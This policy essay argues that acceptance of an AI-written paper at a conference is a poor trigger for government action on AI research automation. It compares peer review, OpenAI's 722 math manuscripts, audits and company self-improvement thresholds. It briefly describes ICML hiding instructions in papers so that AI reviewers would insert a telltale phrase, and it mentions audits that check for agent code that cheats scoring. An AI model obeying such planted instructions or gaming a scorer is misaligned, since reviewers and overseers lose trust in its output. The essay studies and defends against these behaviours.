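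Judgment by outsiders is also becoming a weaker argument for the criterion, because some of those outsiders now use AI to review papers. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports an estimate that AI probably generated 21% of the reviews at one conference in 2025. ICML requires authors to review other submissions and bans them from using AI to do it. To detect violations, it hid instructions in the papers it sent out that would make an AI insert a telltale phrase into its review. ICML caught about 2% of authors this way and rejected their papers. Reviewers could have found and removed the instructions, so 2% is a minimum. AI reviewers tend to be generous, and a rewrite without new experiments can raise their scores, so the acceptance of an AI-written paper may partly reflect an AI reviewer's opinion of its prose.

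### Who decides whether the alarm goes off?

A trigger should be hard for the people it monitors to control. Here they have almost complete control.

Some companies have a normal commercial reason to want AI-written papers accepted, even if that sets off a government trigger. Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, told R&D World that peer review "builds credibility for the automated research scientists we're building". Such a company can keep submitting until a paper gets in. The 2024 version of The AI Scientist wrote papers for about $15 each, so generating fifty would cost about $750, and reviewers would do most of the work. Even if each paper had only a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one getting in would be 92%.

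A company that wants to avoid scrutiny can simply submit nothing. If its researchers want credit for a result, they can rewrite the text, put their own names on the paper, and describe the AI as a tool, which may be true. None of this requires lying to a government. The companies with the most advanced automation also have the most to lose from attention, so the trigger would mostly catch small firms looking for customers.

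Conference organisers would also affect how often the trigger fired, although warning governments is not their job. If every venue adopted the ban at ICLR's main conference, it would fire only when authors secretly broke the rules. It would fire dozens of times a year if a few more venues followed Agents4Science. Neither change would be evidence about research inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Peer review would also delay the trigger. For NeurIPS 2021, authors submitted their papers by 28 May and learned the decisions on 28 September, four months later. The research is even older than that by the time of a decision, because it was done before submission. Workshops decide faster, but their papers are a weaker signal. Anthropic trained three new models between July and October 2026, so a paper submitted in July for a four-month review could be several models out of date by the time of the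 decision. In the fast scenario that Chan, Winter and colleagues describe, AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half, and four months of review would take up more than a fifth of that time.

### What would a count of papers signal?

A government might count papers instead of relying on a single event. OpenAI's release of mathematical results on 6 October 2026 is a good test of that idea because it is by far the largest such release. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 372 mathematical problems across them.

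A count of accepted papers would have been zero, because OpenAI put the manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, without waiting for any journal. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Michael Douglas, a Harvard mathematician, said the day marked the start of "a new era" for mathematics. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about which calculations are hard even to approximate. If even a modest share of the claims hold up, a trigger based on accepted papers would have missed one of the year's most important signs of what AI can do.

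Counting the 722 manuscripts would overstate the number of separate achievements, which is at most about half that. Several manuscripts can belong to one "result family", OpenAI's term for a main result together with its consequences and alternative proofs. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised another 14. One of the withdrawn manuscripts had a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on that manuscript.

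A trigger could count only proofs that a computer has checked. OpenAI released many of its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A Lean proof settles whether the argument works. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* notes that mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and decide whether the result matters.

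That judgment leaves even fewer papers. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. He looked soon after the release, and number theory may not be typical, so we can't apply his proportions to the other 692. His reading also took expert time, which counting papers was supposed to save. Peer review of the whole set would be slow. With three reviews per paper and the average workload of an ICLR reviewer in 2025, it would need about 830 reviewers, and few people can follow most of these proofs. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

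OpenAI disclosed how many problems it gave the model, which the makers of AI-scientist systems rarely do. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the number at roughly 4,000. If each result family answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing on about 9% of them. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI itself decided which results were significant enough, and that it hasn't published its prompts. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the 9% were the hard problems or the easy ones.

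This evidence probably tells us more about AI research than a workshop paper does. Chan, Winter and colleagues explain that recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from models that learn from fast, reliable feedback on their own attempts. AI research offers some of the same feedback, since an agent can change a training program and measure the effect. But this feedback is less conclusive than checking whether a proof is right, because the results of an experiment on a small model may not carry over to a large one. The manuscripts also don't show whether OpenAI has used this model to improve its next one, which is what a government would want to know.

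The release also depended entirely on OpenAI. The company announced in September that the model had solved more than 100 open problems, and published the proofs weeks later on a date it chose. The Information Age commentary suggests the timing may have been related to a planned stock-market launch. Whatever the motive, a count of such releases measures what a developer wants to show, so it lacks the independence that made accepted papers attractive.

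### Which mistake costs more?

False alarms waste officials' time and damage the government's credibility. If a government had adopted the workshop version of this trigger in early 2025, officials would have spent some weeks investigating three small companies, only to learn that their systems trained tiny networks. The lost staff time is minor, but the damage to credibility lasts longer, because companies could cite the false alarm the next time the government demanded information. With dozens of acceptances a year, officials would soon stop investigating them.

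If an alarm fails to go off, a government loses time that it may not be able to make up. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that some defences can't speed up as quickly as the threats. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Losing half a year when threats begin to speed up could matter far more than a few wasted investigations.

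This asymmetry is a good argument for sensitive triggers in general. If a missed alarm does a hundred times as much harm as a false one, preventing one miss is worth dozens of false alarms. People accept this trade-off with smoke detectors, which sometimes go off when toast burns.

A government could make the paper criterion more sensitive by counting workshops as well as main conferences, or two-page papers as well as full ones. This would cause many more false alarms from companies that want publicity. It would still miss developers that keep their work private, because they submit no papers of any kind.

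Such a trigger could even make a government more likely to miss frontier research automation, because officials who have agreed on a warning sign have a reason to wait for it. In 2026, a government waiting for NeurIPS to publish a paper with an AI author could have cited the lack of one as a reason not to act, while Anthropic was telling investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for accelerated research.

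A government could write to the leading developers every quarter to ask how much of their research they have automated, without waiting for a conference to accept an AI-written paper. Using acceptance as a trigger would do little harm if it only required the government to send that letter, but it would be unnecessary.

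## Could a stricter criterion based on papers work?

A legislator who liked the simplicity of waiting for an accepted AI-written paper could answer most objections by adding conditions. The criterion could require acceptance at a main conference, or require the developer to submit everything its system wrote. It could also require outsiders to inspect the logs, repeat the work or set the question. Each condition would fix a problem, but most would also make it harder for anybody to check the criterion for free, which was its appeal.

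### A harder venue and a full count

Requiring acceptance at a main conference would rule out the workshop papers by The AI Scientist and Carl, but most of the problems with reviewing would remain. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments, not to verify every line. Luck also still decides whether many papers are accepted.

Luck matters much less if the developer has to submit every paper from a number of runs fixed in advance. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper had a 17% chance of acceptance if another committee rejected it and a 49% chance if that committee accepted it. At those rates, 20 papers of the rejected kind have a 98% chance of meeting a criterion that requires one acceptance. If the criterion requires seven, their chance falls to about 4%, while 20 papers of the accepted kind still have a 93% chance.

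These figures are only rough because they again treat each paper's chances as independent. One batch would also need 60 reviews, the full load of about 23 ICLR reviewers. The developer would choose when to take the test, so it could practice in private until it was confident of passing. The measured yield would still be real, but a government would learn very little from the date of the alarm.

### Records, audits and replication

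A complete record of human input would settle some questions that outsiders can't settle now. Intology says that Zochi did the research for its ACL paper itself, while Luo and colleagues describe Zochi and Carl as assistants whose output human experts must verify before the experiments, before the writing, and after the writing. Both descriptions could be accurate. With a complete record, outsiders could find out whether anyone at those checkpoints ever sent the work back and, if so, what they told the system.

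Kirgis and colleagues documented every intervention in their own runs, so such a record is feasible. But human judgment can also shape a run before it starts. In their pilot runs, the agents settled on an approach too quickly, so the team told later agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged that they had done enough. A supervisor might give a student the same advice. The team disclosed this rule, but a log that began with the run would not have included it.

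An audit of code and logs catches many problems that reviewers can't see. Meng and colleagues propose a standard for such audits, called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim in a paper to trace back to a recorded source. Citations must point to real works with the stated content, numbers must come from the output of an experiment, descriptions of the method must match the code, and conclusions must follow from these other claims. Their audit reruns the code to check the score, looks for code that cheats the scoring program, looks up the references, and compares the described method with the code.

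None of those checks tests whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. They wouldn't have caught the agent that tried a few of TabPFN's internal signals and concluded that such signals offered no advantage. They could easily have missed the leaked test questions in *Compositional Regularization*, because rerunning the code would have given much the same numbers. The comparison of method and code might have flagged the wrong penalty, although Meng and colleagues count a mismatch only when the paper describes a fundamentally different algorithm. An auditor looking specifically for leaks would have had a better chance of finding the leaked questions, so what an audit catches depends a lot on which faults it is designed to look for.

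Independent replication has a similar weakness if the replicators reuse the original code, because they also reuse its bugs. Writing new code from the paper's description is a better test. Replicating *Compositional Regularization* this way would have required penalising changes in the hidden state, which the original experiment never did.

Even a successful replication shows only that one finding is true. A government would care more about whether the system regularly produces good findings, and testing that requires rerunning the system. Outsiders can rerun The AI Scientist but not Carl or Zochi, which Luo and colleagues list as closed.

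### Questions from outside

If outsiders set the question, a developer can't pick one that suits its system. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues worked this way, with questions whose answers weren't yet public. The result was uncertain beforehand, when the team's collaborators gave a median chance of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a "weak accept".

However, grading takes an expert days, and the team tested only two questions. A system that succeeds half the time would have a 25% chance of failing both. The test also leaves out choosing a problem, which is one of the hardest parts of research at a frontier developer. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of steadily improving a known score. If it is mostly steady improvement, a company could automate much of its work with agents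 that fail every shadow evaluation.

The last possible fix is to require that the result improve a large model. This would at least connect the criterion to the hazard, but it would make the paper unnecessary, because a developer can use an improvement without writing it up. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that this is missing from OpenAI's 81-page system card.

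### How three cases would do

"Undecided" in this table means that the public information doesn't settle the matter.

| Condition | The AI Scientist's workshop paper | Zochi's ACL paper | Shadow evaluations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-conference standard | Fails: its makers rated it below that standard | Meets | Fails: the graders rejected both papers |
| Every output judged | Fails: people chose 3 of 37 write-ups | Undecided: Intology submitted one paper and hasn't said how many it passed over | Mostly meets: the team disclosed its poor pilot runs but didn't have them graded |
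| Record of human input | Mostly meets: its makers published counts for each stage of selection | Undecided: a company summary, no log | Meets |
| Audit of code and logs | Fails: its makers found the wrong penalty and repeated test questions | Undecided: Intology checked the code itself | Partly meets: the team found no misrepresentation, but detailed logs are public for only one project |
| Independent replication | Undecided: its makers reran parts of it | Undecided | Undecided: the same team repeated one project with another model, which also failed |
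| Unpublished question from outsiders | Fails | Fails: Zochi chose its own direction, according to Intology | Meets |
| Improves a large model | Fails: a tiny network and no gain | Fails: it tests models' refusals | Fails: neither paper answered its question |

Zochi's paper clearly meets only one condition. Four others are undecided, and Intology could resolve most of them by publishing its records. The shadow evaluations were good tests, but the agents failed them.

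The best version of the criterion would combine these conditions. Outside researchers would supply, say, 20 unpublished questions. The developer's newest model, released or not, would write one paper on each, and the researchers would grade all 20 by the standard of a main conference. An independent auditor would have the code, the logs and a record of everything people did. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 for the language model in each run. At that rate, the test would cost $60,000 plus chips and the experts' time, which a government could easily afford.

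That is an exam, though, and involves no conference. Officials would also have to persuade or compel a company to let outsiders test its unreleased model, so they couldn't simply watch for a public event.

### Thresholds that already exist

None of the main company or legal thresholds depends on a published paper. In February, Anthropic (2026) worded its threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, the company clarified that this meant the growth of AI capabilities overall, not the productivity of its researchers. The two can differ greatly, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips.

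The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy also had a threshold much closer to the idea of an AI scientist: the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached it, but said that ruling it out confidently was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company liked. If Anthropic struggled to tell whether the model could replace a junior researcher, even though it could watch the model work alongside its staff every day, a conference reviewer who sees only a paper has little chance of telling.

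Measuring the pace of progress reveals an acceleration only after it has happened, so Anthropic also considers what it expects to happen. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, the company declared in its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, it said that this model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration promptly and might miss one in future.

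The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of model to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

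*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI certifies its own results. The GPT-5.5 system card includes outside evaluations of biological and cyber risks, but none of self-improvement. The essay also criticizes OpenAI for not explaining how a "superhuman" research scientist would differ from today's systems, which already beat people at narrow tasks. These definitions may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

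The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. Google reaches one when its use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the other when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at a comparable cost.

The laws are less specific. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly address catastrophic harm, and neither sets a level of research automation at which a company must act. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when identifying risks, but leaves them to define their own risk levels. To comply with the California law and the EU code, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance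 Framework* in May. Its announcement lists cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not self-improvement, although that could come under loss of control.

| Text | What counts | Who judges | Is a government told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired paper test (hypothetical) | Quality of research on outsiders' questions | Outside experts and an auditor | Yes, if it commissions the test |
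| Anthropic's policy | Pace of AI progress | Anthropic; its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review | Through public reports; in November, through a filing for investors |
| OpenAI's framework | Help to researchers, or speed of a new model generation | OpenAI, advised by an internal safety group | The framework is a company policy and creates no legal duty |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Faster progress, or automation of a whole team | Google | Google aims to share information about serious unmitigated risks |
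| EU code | Risk levels that the developer defines | The developer, with some outside evaluation | Yes, the EU's AI Office |
| California law | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | The developer | Yes, summaries and incident reports to the state's emergency office |
| New York law | Mainly catastrophic harm and safety incidents | The developer | Yes, incidents within 72 hours |

The repaired test improves on the company thresholds because outsiders would do the judging and everyone would know the pass mark beforehand. But it measures whether a model can do research alone, and automation can speed up a company long before that. This happened at Anthropic, where researchers mostly use models as assistants. Kirgis and colleagues published their two rejections on 10 August 2026, exactly three months before Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold, so a government relying on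 the test would have been wrongly reassured.

This may be partly because the team tested Opus 4.8, a released model, while Anthropic was using newer ones. The version of the test with unreleased models might have done better, but that again depends on the company's cooperation.

### Relevance and disclosure

An accepted paper is easy to check but has little to do with developing the next frontier model. Stricter conditions tie the criterion more closely to the hazard, but with each one a government needs more from the developer: first a list of failed attempts, then logs, and finally access to the model.

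A simple number doesn't avoid this problem. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. As InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, they would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

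exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between ten equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, which it calculated with internal code.

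One way around trade secrets is to have evaluators work inside the company, where they can see confidential evidence and publish a conclusion without the details, as METR did at Anthropic. The public then has to trust the evaluator, which is still better than having to trust the developer, as long as the company can't choose or dismiss evaluators based on what they find.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to require such evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block either step. These rules would cover the period when a new model first helps with research.

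The speed limit would require a developer to wait a fixed time before using a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Because the rule would apply to every new frontier model, nobody would first have to detect research automation or decide whether it had gone too far. A regulator would still need inside access to check that the company was waiting.

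OpenAI made a looser proposal in September, described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). It wants shared international measures of progress towards self-improvement, and human oversight rules that would trigger an immediate review. National governments would decide whether to make these law, and OpenAI doesn't want them to become a licensing system.

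How much of this becomes law is uncertain. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Companies may also comply only on paper. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) reports policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its own safety policy has no binding provisions on internal use. A law with the same gap would miss most research automation.

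### What an accepted paper can still be used for

An official who reads about an accepted AI-written paper can reasonably spend an afternoon finding out which model the system used, how many papers the developer tried to publish, and what work people did. If the answers are interesting, the official can use the next routine information request to ask frontier developers whether they use anything like this system to improve their own models, and what has come of it.

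Governments can also use public papers to check what companies report privately. If a developer tells a government that its agents can't yet handle research projects, then publishes a strong paper with logs showing that an agent did nearly all the work, the government should ask for an explanation. There may be a good one, such as that the system works only on one kind of problem. Using papers this way is better than using them as a trigger, because officials can weigh the venue, the logs and the number of attempts without having to decide whether the case fits a legal definition.

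Officials can infer almost nothing from the absence of a paper. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a certain developer has largely automated its research. Suppose also, for illustration, that a developer with such automation has a 10% chance of publishing an AI-written paper in a given year, and one without it has a 5% chance. If a paper appears, the officials should raise their estimate from 20% to 33%. If a year passes without one, they should lower it only to 19%.
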